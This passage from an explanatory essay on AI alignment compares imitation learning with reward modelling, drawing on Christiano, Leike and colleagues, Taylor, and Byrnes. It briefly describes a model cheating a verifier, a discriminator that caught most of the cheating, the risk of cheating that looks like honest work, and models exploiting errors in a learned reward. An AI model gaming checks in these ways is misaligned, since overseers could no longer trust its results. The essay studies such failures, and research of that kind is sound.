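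In Damani and colleagues' experiment with a cheatable verifier, a discriminator stopped most of the cheating that such penalties had not. This is encouraging for the adversarial approach, but the discriminator would have helped less if the model had found a way to cheat that looked like honest work.

### Imitation compared with a learned reward

A safe system must also be able to do the job, or people won't use it. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano wrote that the difficulty with scaling imitation is that it may stop working, leading developers to replace it, rather than that it becomes dangerous.

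In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) compared imitation with *reward modelling*, the approach they preferred. In reward modelling, a network learns a reward from people's feedback on a system's behaviour, and reinforcement learning trains the system on that reward. They accepted that a good enough imitator of an aligned person should itself be aligned, but had four reservations about imitation.

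Imitation needs demonstrations from experts at the task, whose time is expensive, whereas non-experts can often give feedback. Leike and colleagues were unsure whether imitation or learning from feedback needs more data overall.

Actions also reveal little of the thinking behind them. Someone may solve a problem by noticing an analogy with a different field, and the finished solution won't show it. Cai and colleagues' results with RARO have since weakened this objection, because their model developed useful reasoning from finished answers alone. But this is only partly good for safety, because the critic judged only the answers, and the model's reasoning didn't have to resemble a person's.

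The third reservation is that a learned reward might remain valid in unfamiliar situations more often than copied behaviour does, and GAIL doesn't produce a reward that could be used there.

Finally, a perfect imitator can be no better than its demonstrator, except in speed and consistency. Leike and colleagues want systems that can find something like Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 and which no human would have recommended. A discriminator trained on human games would have penalised that move for being unlike what humans do, which is also why it would penalise a catastrophic action.

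DeepMind's simulated robot is a case in point, since it outdid people at building towers only after training on human feedback.

Christiano proposed addressing the limit on performance by improving the demonstrator. If Hugh works with AI assistants, Arthur learns to imitate the whole team, and the next Hugh can use Arthur as an assistant. Christiano suspected that this could make full use of AI's capabilities, but called it a big open question. Mistakes from each round would carry over to the next, so the safety argument would depend on the team remaining as trustworthy as Hugh alone.

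A system trained by reward modelling may exploit errors in the learned reward. Leike and colleagues propose correcting these errors by collecting feedback throughout training, much as GAIL keeps refitting its discriminator. They list GAIL among the ways of learning from reward feedback, with demonstrations as the feedback. The important difference is that GAIL's discriminator rewards resemblance to the demonstrations, while a reward model can give high reward to results that no person would have produced, whether good or bad.

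They concluded that imitation was unlikely to compete with other methods in the long run, but might be a useful intermediate step if it produced research assistants that help with alignment. Taylor and colleagues had a similar doubt. To imitate an engineer designing a new jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be much harder to learn than engineering.

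If so, the most capable systems may not be imitators, no matter how safe imitation is. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes expects future AI to differ from today's language models. He thinks it will pursue its goals with callous indifference to people unless researchers make a conceptual breakthrough.
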